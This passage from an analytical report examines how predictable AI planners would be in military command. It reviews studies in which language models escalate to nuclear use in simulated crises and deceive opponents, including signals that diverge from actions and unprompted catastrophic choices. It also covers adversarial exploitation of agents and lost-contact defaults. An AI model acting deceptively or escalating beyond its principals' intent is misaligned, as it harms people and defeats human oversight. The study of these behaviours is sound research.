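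Experiments from 2026 in other games support the same conclusion. In one, reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze each trained player and then trained a new opponent solely to beat it. Players that had learned in two-player training were mostly harder to exploit than one that had learned alone, but every player eventually lost more than half of its games against its new opponent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents for a card game could be closely matched in direct play and still differ by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them. The experiment trained only one such opponent per agent, so the exact gap is uncertain. Two military planners with equal records in ordinary exercises may therefore differ widely in how easily an enemy can exploit them.

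The enemy can also take options away. Staff often rehearse for random losses, such as a flooded road or a broken lorry, but an enemy will destroy the bridge that the column needs most. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents in simple games, including a small poker game, where an adversary could remove some of their moves. Practising with randomly missing moves reduced the agents' losses by about a quarter in one version and did not help in another. The paper concludes that an effective defence probably has to protect the few options that matter most, or provide substitutes. For the column, that would mean guarding the bridge or finding another crossing.

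### Planners that react to each other

Two opposing planners can also create a situation that neither side wanted. The brigade's planner moves artillery towards the border road to protect the column. The enemy's planner classifies this as preparation for an attack and brings up a reserve, and the brigade's planner responds by moving up more artillery. Within an hour, both commanders have to decide whether to fight a border battle, although each planner followed a sensible rule at every step. The two sides could not have tested for this together because each keeps its software secret.

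Something similar has happened between one automated system and one human. In March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, another Patriot radar locked onto an F-16. Both the radar and the F-16 were American. The pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died.

Stock markets show what can happen when many automated systems interact. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, setting off high-speed trading programs. Others have disputed that account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre finds broad agreement that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, and did so more than 1,000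 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which no outside authority could stop the fighting.

*When Actions Disappear* gives limited recent evidence that interference does more damage when opponents adapt to each other. An agent's losses were about 16% larger when its opponent was learning at the same time than when the opponent's play was fixed. The experiments used simple games, so this figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for armies.

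### Whether careful organisations can avoid accidents

Scharre's wider argument draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before people have time to step in. Scharre argues that such systems will eventually have accidents, even if each kind of accident is rare.

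His textbook case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut off. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

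Rare failures also accumulate with use. During the 2003 invasion, 60 Patriot batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had perhaps millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a system that made this mistake only once in 10,000 encounters would make it about 100 times in a million. The Patriots made the mistake far less often than that, but still shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements.

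Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After the loss of USS Thresher in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years.

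Scharre accepts this record but doubts that others could copy it. Most of the American armed forces do not work like the submarine service, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. The American military has not always taken such care even with nuclear weapons. In 2007 a bomber crew flew six of them between two bases without knowing they were on board.

A commander needs to know how often accidents will happen, not just that they will happen eventually, which is true of anything that can fail. SUBSAFE is strong evidence that an organisation can make accidents much rarer. It is weaker evidence about planners, because a submarine's design changes slowly, while a planner may receive a new model every few months. Unlike the sea, an enemy can also study the planner and wants it to fail.

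Part of Scharre's case is out of date. In 2016 he described autonomous systems as unable to use common sense or step outside their instructions, but a language model can at least sometimes recognise that an order makes no sense. His argument about coupling still holds, because the accident at Three Mile Island happened even with trained people in the control room. The argument applies more when a planner leaves people no time to notice a mistake, as when it sends new orders to a whole air defence network every few seconds. It applies less when the planner is directing a column that is still three hours from a turning.

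### A government that changes its aims

At hour 40, the government opens ceasefire talks and no longer wants the column near the neutral border. The route that was best the day before is now wrong, even though nothing on the battlefield has changed.

In 1950, United Nations forces in Korea first fought to push the North Korean army back across the 38th parallel. After their success at Inchon, they set out to unify the country. When China intervened, their governments gradually returned to something close to the original aim. Staff who had prepared branch plans for one aim needed new plans twice in about a year.

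A change in the other direction, from peace to war, can be just as problematic. Scharre imagines an autonomous radar-hunting drone patrolling during a crisis. It might attack a radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, even though its government did not intend to start fighting.

Ministers may change an aim because of an election, an ally's objection or public anger at casualties. A planner will not find such changes by searching through enemy moves. Staff can prepare for the changes that ministers are willing to name, though three possible aims would triple the number of branches they have to plan. But a government may not know what it would settle for, or may refuse to write it down in case the enemy finds out.

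### Events nobody had a concept for

Economists use the term "unforeseen contingencies" for possible events that people do not think of when they make a plan or sign a contract. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) trace similar ideas through many fields under other names, including "unknown unknowns", "unawareness" and "unknowledge".

Many surprises come from dangers that people knew about and neglected. When the Patriot shot down the British Tornado, the system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. That system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had fixed it. The F-22 failure looks more like an event that nobody had conceived of. The testers apparently hadn't considered that the software might fail at the date line, so they couldn't have given that failure even a low probability.

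Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, shows how people's choices differ between an event they have never imagined and one they give a probability of zero. An event is "null" for someone if what happens in it makes no difference to any of their choices. A staff officer who is certain that the enemy company will not surrender treats "it surrenders" as null, but he relies heavily on "it does not surrender", for instance by committing all his guards to the march. An officer who has never thought of surrender treats both as null. Asking the second officer for a probability would be useful mainly because the question would make him think of surrender.

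People can also know that they are likely to have missed something. *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (Kochov, 2018) models a person who knows this and takes it into account when making choices. Kochov distinguishes this from ambiguity, in which someone can name an event but does not know how likely it is. A commander who is unsure whether a bridge will hold faces ambiguity and can send an engineer to inspect it. Keeping a battalion in reserve "for whatever comes up" is a way to prepare for events the commander cannot name.

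People can understand an event and still be unable to describe it fully in writing. *Unforeseen contingencies* models events whose consequences and probabilities the parties know, but for which any description leaves out features that matter. The commander may know when a village is too fragile to drive through, but if she writes "no more than 200 inhabitants", she leaves out the narrow street, the school and the season. *Partial Awareness* (2018) makes a related point about contracts, which can refer only to contingencies that the parties have words for. It also shows that a general concept can cover cases that a party cannot list. Similarly, "anything the neutral government would regard as an attack" covers more than a list of forbidden roads.

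The theory is unfinished. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, noted that hurdles remained before economists could apply such models to contracts. For the brigade, the theory implies that a coverage figure of 95% is incomplete if the staff calculated it from their own list.

### What more computing, testing and planning can reduce

These remedies work unevenly:

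| Source of unforeseen decisions | More computing | More testing | Wider plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many combinations | Large help | Helps, but cannot reach every case | Help, with diminishing returns |
| Hidden or false information | Limited help without new reports | Shows how the planner handles bad reports | Help if there is a branch for each possibility |
| An enemy searching for gaps | Defeats some attacks | Stops known attacks better than new ones | Help until the enemy adapts |
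| Planners reacting to each other | May make it worse by speeding up both sides | Limited by the enemy's secrecy | Help if they build in pauses |
| Changed political aims | Almost none | Almost none | Help with changes that ministers will name |
| Events nobody had conceived | Helps only within what the planner can represent | Finds some by accident | Help mainly through spare troops and time |

A planner with more computing power may still find things that the staff never considered, as it did with the logging track. It could represent the track because the track was on the map. But if the enemy in a simulation can only fight or retreat, even a million runs would not produce a surrender offer.

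A headquarters could use records of its exercises to estimate how often unplanned situations will still arise. After each decision point, officers would note whether a branch of the plan covered it, whether someone had listed it and dismissed it as unlikely, or whether it was new to everyone. A statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, then gives the chance that the next situation will be of a kind never seen before. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of situations recorded. If 200 decision points included 12 kinds that appeared only once, the chance would be about 6%. The estimate depends on war resembling the exercises, so it would be too low against an enemy who avoids familiar situations.

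Another method is to have two teams list possible situations separately. If one names 60, the other names 50 and 30 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The teams have named 80 between them, which leaves about 20 that neither thought of. Officers who attended the same schools tend to share ideas, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missed situations too low. A diplomat or a local engineer would therefore be a better choice for the second team than another officer.

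When an enemy may be searching for the planner's weaknesses, a test has to include an attacker. A headquarters could give a separate team a copy of the planner and a fixed amount of time and computing, record how quickly the team finds a situation that the planner handles badly, and repeat the test after each repair. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an automated method that searches for such situations without training a new opponent, so repeating the search takes less computing. Tseng and colleagues also check whether the system makes losing blunders that a person would avoid. Staff could apply the same standard to a planner's orders.

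There are too few live exercises to support fine comparisons. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports a win rate over 1,000 games that was still uncertain by about three percentage points either way. With 20 exercises, the uncertainty would be about 22 points, so most of the testing has to take place in simulation, which leaves out some real conditions.

These tests cover political aims only if someone in the exercise can change them. Former ministers or senior officials could play the government and be allowed to change the operation's purpose halfway through, without warning the staff.

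## Whether behaviour in one simulated crisis predicts behaviour in the next

Rehearsals help a commander only if the planner behaves in the next crisis much as it did in the last one. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary governments and recorded their choices. Few of these experiments were designed to measure predictability, but their results can be used to check whether someone who had seen a model's earlier games could have predicted its choices in later ones.

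A planner may act differently from what a commander expects for three reasons. It may vary by chance, even when nothing has changed. It may react to a change of wording that makes no difference to the military problem. Or it may change its strategy because the situation is different, as a good officer would. By repeating one rehearsal many times, a commander can learn how much the planner varies by chance, but not how it will act in situations that the rehearsal left out.

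### The first experiments

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a simulated 14-day crisis among eight countries. Elbaum and Panter describe the design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), where they repeat part of the experiment. One model at a time controlled all eight countries, and each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times. All the models escalated at first, and Elbaum and Panter report that the models' decisions followed no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Ten runs are too few to rule out such outliers. If a model takes some action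 in one run out of 50, there is about an 82% chance that the action won't appear in ten runs.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

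The models that Rivera and colleagues used, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes a 2025 test in which 12 later models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Later experiments differed mainly in design. Some let games run long enough for players to acquire reputations and compared models' announcements with their actions. Others repeated identical situations often enough to measure how much the results varied by chance.

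### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which two players each led a fictional nuclear power against the other. The players were drawn from three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough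 lead won the game. Once a model chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would raise its action by one to three steps. The simulation told only that side that the escalation was accidental.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

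| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. Claude's average action score changed little, from 187 without a deadline to 198 with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. A commander who used Claude as her planner and had seen only the open-ended games could have predicted its general level of aggression quite accurately and still been wrong about who would win with a deadline, because GPT-5.2's behaviour had changed.

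These results come from few games. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2's, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The figure for Claude's record is also about 6%, but that isn't separate evidence, because three of Claude's four losses were GPT-5.2's wins. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight games with deadlines.

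GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with deadlines, counting both sides of its game against itself. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 times, so this change is harder to attribute to luck. Payne suspects that the restraint comes from training in which human raters reward cautious answers, and that this training sets a high threshold for escalation without prohibiting it. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

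Forecasts of what the models would not do were more accurate than forecasts of results. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions. A commander could have relied on that pattern, but she would probably have had to order her planner to give up a hopeless position if she wanted it to.

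Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose all-out nuclear war in its 14 appearances. That record is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either, but it reached that level twice, when accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. A government that correctly predicted GPT-5.2 would not choose all-out war could therefore still have ended up in one. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game.

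### Was it the deadline or the scenario?

No story in the tournament appeared both with and without a deadline. The open-ended games concerned a country's reputation with its allies or a shift of power between the two states. The games with deadlines used four other stories, and three of them included further reasons to use nuclear weapons. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the models read that their governments faced destruction and "all options must be considered". In a third, one side was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Any of these might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even if there had been no deadline.

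Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two causes, but argues that each model behaved too consistently across the stories for the stories' details to explain the change. His best evidence is the fourth story, a race for mining rights. Neither country's survival was at stake, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games. The side with more territory at turn 15 would win all the rights, and on that turn GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its choice, but here it fits the behaviour.

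Payne's notes also mention games outside the main comparison. In the first-strike story without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate, even though it had been briefed that survival depended on striking first. In one version of the mining race, it was still trying to avoid nuclear use at turn 40. Both cases suggest that the deadline mattered more than the story, but Payne does not say how many of these games were played.

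A clean test would play all seven stories with and without a deadline. With three pairs of models and ten repeats of each combination, that would take 420 games. Until someone runs it, a headquarters should assume that its planner may behave differently as a deadline approaches. The planner directing the relief column has 72 hours. If it has been careful for the first 60 but the column is now far behind schedule, its earlier caution may not predict how it will behave in the last 12.

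### Signals and forecasts

Payne also recorded how often a model did what it had announced, and how well it forecast its opponent:

| | Action matched signal | Forecast within 50 points | Average forecast error | Underestimated opponent by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 72% | 66% | 85 points | 6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 75% | 59% | 97 points | 11% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50% | 51% | 149 points | 8% |

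Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 points were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

Some of that pattern comes from how he measured it. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. All conventional warfare lies between 40 and 100 points, so a model could announce economic sanctions (30) and launch a ground advance (70), and this would still count as a match. At the top of the ladder, neighbouring options are usually at least 100 points apart, so even a one-step difference usually counted as a mismatch. Grouping the results by the action taken also makes overshooting more common at high levels, because few possible signals are more aggressive than a very aggressive action. The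 percentages therefore exaggerate the contrast between low and high stakes, though Claude may well have deceived its opponents.

The signals were meant for the enemy, and a commander would normally see her planner's private choice, so the models' forecasts are more relevant to her. Each model predicted another's actions from its recent record, much as she would try to predict her planner's. Most of the forecasts were right, but some of the errors came at the worst moments. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2's behaviour over 18 turns had led Gemini to expect restraint. Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into total war.

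Predicting that a model would repeat its last action would have failed at the same point. Payne does not report how accurate this simple rule would have been over the whole tournament, so it is unclear how much the models' elaborate assessments of each other improved on it. He also found that a model could recognise a danger and still forecast badly. For example, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but then predicted another threat.

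Accidents made the opponent's behaviour harder to interpret. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents treated them as deliberate. No model sent the other side a message explaining that an escalation had been unintended, though Payne's instructions included this as an option to consider.

### Separating chance, wording and circumstances

Payne reports no identical reruns, so his games can't show how much of the variation was chance. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, supplies that measurement for a much simpler crisis. A model advises the only nuclear power in a two-country contest. The first nine rounds are fixed, and it makes one decision in the tenth and last. A nuclear launch always wins, and the other country can't retaliate. Touchent ran each version of the problem 30 times on each of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in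 these shares of runs:

| Its country's position | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Losing badly** | 97% | 90% |
| **Level** | 93% | 17% |
| **Winning easily** | 40% | 0% |

When its country was winning easily, the model launched in 12 of 30 identical runs (40%), all using the same English text. Two such runs will agree only about half the time, so a commander can learn almost nothing about the next run from one rehearsal. After 30 rehearsals she knows that the model might launch or might not, but the true launch rate could still be anywhere from about 23% to 59%.

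The difference between the columns comes from wording. Touchent intended the two prompts to be equivalent, although another model had translated them. To check that the translation was not responsible, he kept the English prompt and told Sonnet to do all its reasoning in Japanese. The launch rate was 37%, compared with 93% when he told it to reason in English. The 93% may worry a headquarters more, because the prompt was already in English and adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40%. A staff officer revising the planner's instructions could easily add such a sentence without expecting it to matter.

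Reading down the columns shows how strategy changed with circumstances. Sonnet launched less often when it had less to gain, which is what most commanders would want. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern more sharply, launching in 90% of English runs when losing and in none when level or winning. Anyone who had tested it only in a level contest would have badly misjudged it, though someone who had seen all three positions could have predicted it well. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, which made it even easier to predict but completely unsuitable as a planner.

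A commander can reduce chance variation by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. When Elbaum and Panter lowered it from 1.0 to 0.01 in their version of the Rivera experiment, the range of escalation scores shrank from roughly 1–12 to 1–5. Average escalation also fell by 48%, so the setting changed the model's typical behaviour as well as its consistency. They tested only one small model, ten times at each setting. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text may answer differently when the wording changes.

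Menus of preset actions probably hide some of the variation a real planner would show. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and colleagues, let five models write their recommendations in their own words. Answers to identical requests differed far more than rephrasing could explain. The models were more consistent when asked to respond to a particular incident than when asked what to do about the crisis in general, perhaps because an incident leaves fewer sensible options. If so, staff could forecast a planner's response to a broken bridge better than its opening plan. In Touchent's more recent results, a model was inconsistent even on a single, narrow decision.

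### What carries over to another model or another crisis

GPT-5.2 appears in both Payne's and Touchent's experiments. In Payne's open-ended games it almost never used nuclear weapons, and even under deadlines it never chose the final step. In Touchent's experiment it chose the final step in every English run, including those in which it was certain to win without it. Among other differences, the opponent in Touchent's experiment had no nuclear weapons, the prompt described the task as an academic game, and the model was set to reason only briefly. The model also made its decision in the last round, which fits Payne's finding about deadlines, but fear of defeat can't explain a launch by a side that was winning easily. Whatever the reason, GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in Touchent's.

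There is some evidence of more lasting habits. Payne compares his results with an earlier study in which he and Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In that study, Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's cooperated even when opponents exploited them, and Claude adapted. Payne sees much the same patterns in the nuclear games, which used a later generation of models, though OpenAI's model fits its earlier pattern only when there is no deadline.

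Other experiments suggest that people can predict the direction of a change in a model's behaviour better than its level of aggression. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) compared four models. GPT-5 and Gemini were highly prone to conflict and Claude Sonnet was strongly cooperative, but changes to the game moved all four in the same direction. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and others in 3,604 games about Greenland's future. They expected every model to escalate more when the scenario presented American coercion as a real possibility, and every model did. Tests of one planner may therefore help staff guess what will make another more aggressive, but not how aggressive it will be.

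Adl and Williams also tried to explain the choices by estimating, from each model's decisions, how much weight it gave to self-interest, returning favours and injuries, equality, respect for norms, and keeping its commitments. These weights could help a principal if they stay the same from one crisis to another. Staff could estimate them in one set of games and use them to predict choices in games with a different story. A close fit to the original games would not show that the weights can predict new choices, since many sets of weights might explain choices already made.

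A model's behaviour can also depend on which country it plays. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Elbaum and Panter report that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The benchmark used a temperature of zero, so random word choice is unlikely to explain these differences. If a British headquarters borrowed a planner that had been tested as a smaller ally, it might therefore find the planner more aggressive than the test suggested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

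A commander might also predict a planner's choice by asking what she would do herself. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) provide a rough test of this method in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of American business students had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33% of the time.

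The fall between rounds probably overstates how quickly models and people diverge. The exercise with the most agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round and so was left out of the second figure. The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks each model for both rounds in a single answer, so the models may have lacked information that the students had. First-round agreement is the fairer measure, and even there the best model differed from the students nearly half the time. Military officers might agree with the models more or less often than the students did.

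The models' explanations did not reliably indicate how severe their actions would be. Stability and de-escalation was the most common theme across all six models' explanations, yet every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe, so the increase may have been a reasonable response to a worsening crisis, but a commander who read only the explanations could still have missed it.

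### Objections to the simulations

Many critics doubt that a model's behaviour when playing a fictional leader shows how it would behave as a planner. Payne told his models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini later praised its own "intuitive with bravado" style, it was repeating its briefing. Payne replies that the models played both leaders, kept their characteristic behaviour in either role, and acted very differently from one another when given the same briefings. This is a good answer to the claim that the script determined everything, but it does not show that a model would act the same way if it believed the war was real. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, so he presented the problem as a board game. A commander would also be surprised if a planner refused an order halfway through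 a campaign.

The rules may also have encouraged escalation. In Payne's game the more aggressive side usually gained territory, and in Touchent's a launch was always the winning move. High rates of nuclear use in such games are weak evidence of what a model would do where escalation has realistic consequences. The games are better evidence about consistency, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed while the rules stayed the same. A fixed menu of actions can offer a nuclear strike to a model that would not have suggested one, but it also prevents a model from inventing a plan like the one that sent the relief column down the logging track.

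Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, as Payne expected would happen to his. The win rates and launch rates are therefore of little use for choosing a planner today, but researchers can apply the same methods to newer models. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because changing the temperature or adding a few words to the instructions greatly reduced escalation in their tests. But the same finding means that small changes to a planner's settings can have large effects that nobody intended, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

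None of the models worked with a human staff. In a headquarters, officers would read the planner's proposals, question them and reject some. The experiments therefore describe the proposals those officers would receive, and the officers' reactions might make the final decisions more or less predictable.

### Scoring people's forecasts

We found no study in which people forecast a language model's choices in a crisis and researchers scored the forecasts. Payne's models forecast each other's behaviour, and Adl and Williams stated general hypotheses, but neither experiment measures how well a commander could predict her planner. The comparison with a human deputy suggested earlier would need such a measure, which should separate the commander's mistakes from the planner's randomness.

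The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, can do this. A forecaster gives a probability that something will happen, such as a launch. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster says p and the planner's true rate is q, the average score over many runs is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

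The first part comes from the planner's randomness, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's error. Suppose an officer has watched Claude Sonnet 4.6 launch in 40% of English runs when winning easily, and forecasts 40% for every later run. If the researchers rerun the same prompt, her average score is 0.24, all of it due to chance. If they switch to Japanese, where the rate is zero, she scores 0.16, all of it due to her error. If they keep the English prompt but put the country in a losing position, where the rate is 97%, she scores about 0.35, of which 0.32 is error.

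A study could give officers the records of a planner's earlier runs and ask them to make forecasts for 40 situations. Ten would repeat earlier situations exactly, ten would change only the wording, ten would change one circumstance, such as a deadline, and ten would be new crises. As in the comparison with a deputy, the officers would forecast moves, results and limits. The researchers would then run each situation 30 times, or 1,200 runs in all, to estimate the true rates. They should compare the officers' forecasts with those of a program that always predicts the planner's past average. If the officers cannot beat that program when circumstances change, the records have not taught them how the planner responds to new circumstances.

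The planner could also forecast its own behaviour, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers two procedures that researchers could adapt. In one, researchers give a model the exact situation and ask it to predict what it would do. In the other, a second model invents similar situations, the first model acts them out, and a grader records how often it takes the action in question. The paper's subtitle calls what models say about themselves "generic", so staff should not assume that asking a planner what it would do can replace running it through similar situations. Officers could make some forecasts after seeing the planner's own prediction and others without it, then compare the scores to see whether it helped.

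## What standing guidance can settle in advance

A commander can make a planner's choices easier to forecast by using standing guidance to rule some out beforehand. This works only if the guidance covers the situation that arises and the planner follows it even when that makes the mission harder.

### What each instrument fixes

Standing guidance combines several instruments. The brigade relieving the coastal town might receive these:

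| Instrument | What it fixes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | The purpose and desired end | "Get supplies to the town within 72 hours so that the garrison can hold out" | The method |
| Priorities | Which goal gives way | "Arriving on time matters more than saving lorries" | How much of one goal to give up for another |
| Prohibitions | Moves the planner must never make | "Do not cross the neutral border" | Every other move |
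| Thresholds | The point at which the answer changes | "Turn back after losing half the lorries" | What to do just short of that point |
| Rules of engagement | When, where and how soldiers may use force | "Return fire, but do not shell inhabited places" | Whether using force is wise |
| Conditions for referral | Which decisions go to a human | "Refer any offer of surrender" | What the human will decide |
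| Lost-contact default | What to do if nobody answers | "Continue on the approved route and start no new attack" | Whether the route still makes sense |

Rules of engagement are mostly prohibitions and thresholds for using force. They would settle when the column may shoot at the enemy company at the ford, but not whether it should accept the company's surrender.

Priorities are hard to write. If lives always come before speed, the planner should hold the column for a day to spare one driver a tiny risk, which no commander wants. Guidance can avoid this by stating how many casualties are acceptable to arrive on time, such as the earlier figure of 100, but few governments would want to put such a number in writing.

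Someone or something also has to recognise when a condition for referral applies. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in targeting, points out that even if a system's code lists the conditions for asking a human, a language model has to interpret them. If three soldiers at the ford wave a white shirt, the commander hears of it only if the planner interprets it as an offer of surrender. The paper concludes that human judgment in such systems becomes largely ineffectual. That conclusion goes too far for conditions that ordinary software can test, such as distance from the border, but the need for interpretation is a serious problem for a condition like "refer anything with political consequences".

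An enemy can exploit the lost-contact default by jamming the radios. If the column halts whenever headquarters falls silent, jamming stops it. If the planner instead carries out whatever it last proposed, jamming removes the commander from the decision. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, counts it as a failure when an agent treats silence as consent to a high-impact decision. A default avoids this failure if it permits only actions the commander has already approved.

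### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit, from standards that call for judgment, such as a duty to drive safely. For the relief column, "stay 500 metres from the hospital" is a rule that a program can check against the map. But it doesn't protect wounded people in a school that became a clinic last night, and it keeps the column away from the hospital even after everyone has left. The standard "do not endanger the sick and wounded" protects the people in the school and lets the column approach the empty hospital, but the planner has to judge what counts as endangering someone.

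Suppose the rule produces what the commander would have wanted in 90 of 100 situations, while a planner applying the standard does so in 95. The standard gives better results, but she cannot tell which five situations will go wrong. Under the rule, she can work out the planner's response to any situation she thinks of, including the ten bad ones. She might accept the standard for conduct in villages and still insist on a rule for the neutral border, where one mistake could widen the war.

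The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on how much work each takes. If lawyers need ten hours to draft a rule, and applying a standard takes an officer 20 minutes each time, the rule saves work after 30 uses. A planner can apply a standard in seconds, but the rule still saves work if an officer has to spend 20 minutes checking the planner's interpretation each time.

Many good instructions combine a specific rule with a broader principle, such as "Stay 500 metres from every hospital on the map, and treat any other place that cares for the wounded the same way." Staff can test such wording before issuing it by giving 20 invented situations to three officers and the planner and asking each what the instruction requires. If the officers disagree, the wording needs revision. If they agree but the planner answers differently, staff have found a misreading before it can cause harm.

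### Who decides when the guidance does not cover the case

Some situations will fall outside any guidance, for the reasons given in the account of unforeseen decisions. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. In practice, nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

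Parties to an agreement leave gaps in it because they did not think of a case, because covering it would take too much time or money, or because nobody could prove whether it had happened. They also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. For example, a commander might leave the choice of road open until the scouts have seen the bridge.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people set for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They were writing about reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use to train AI systems. Written guidance for a language model takes a different form, but its writers also have to say in advance what they want in situations they haven't seen.

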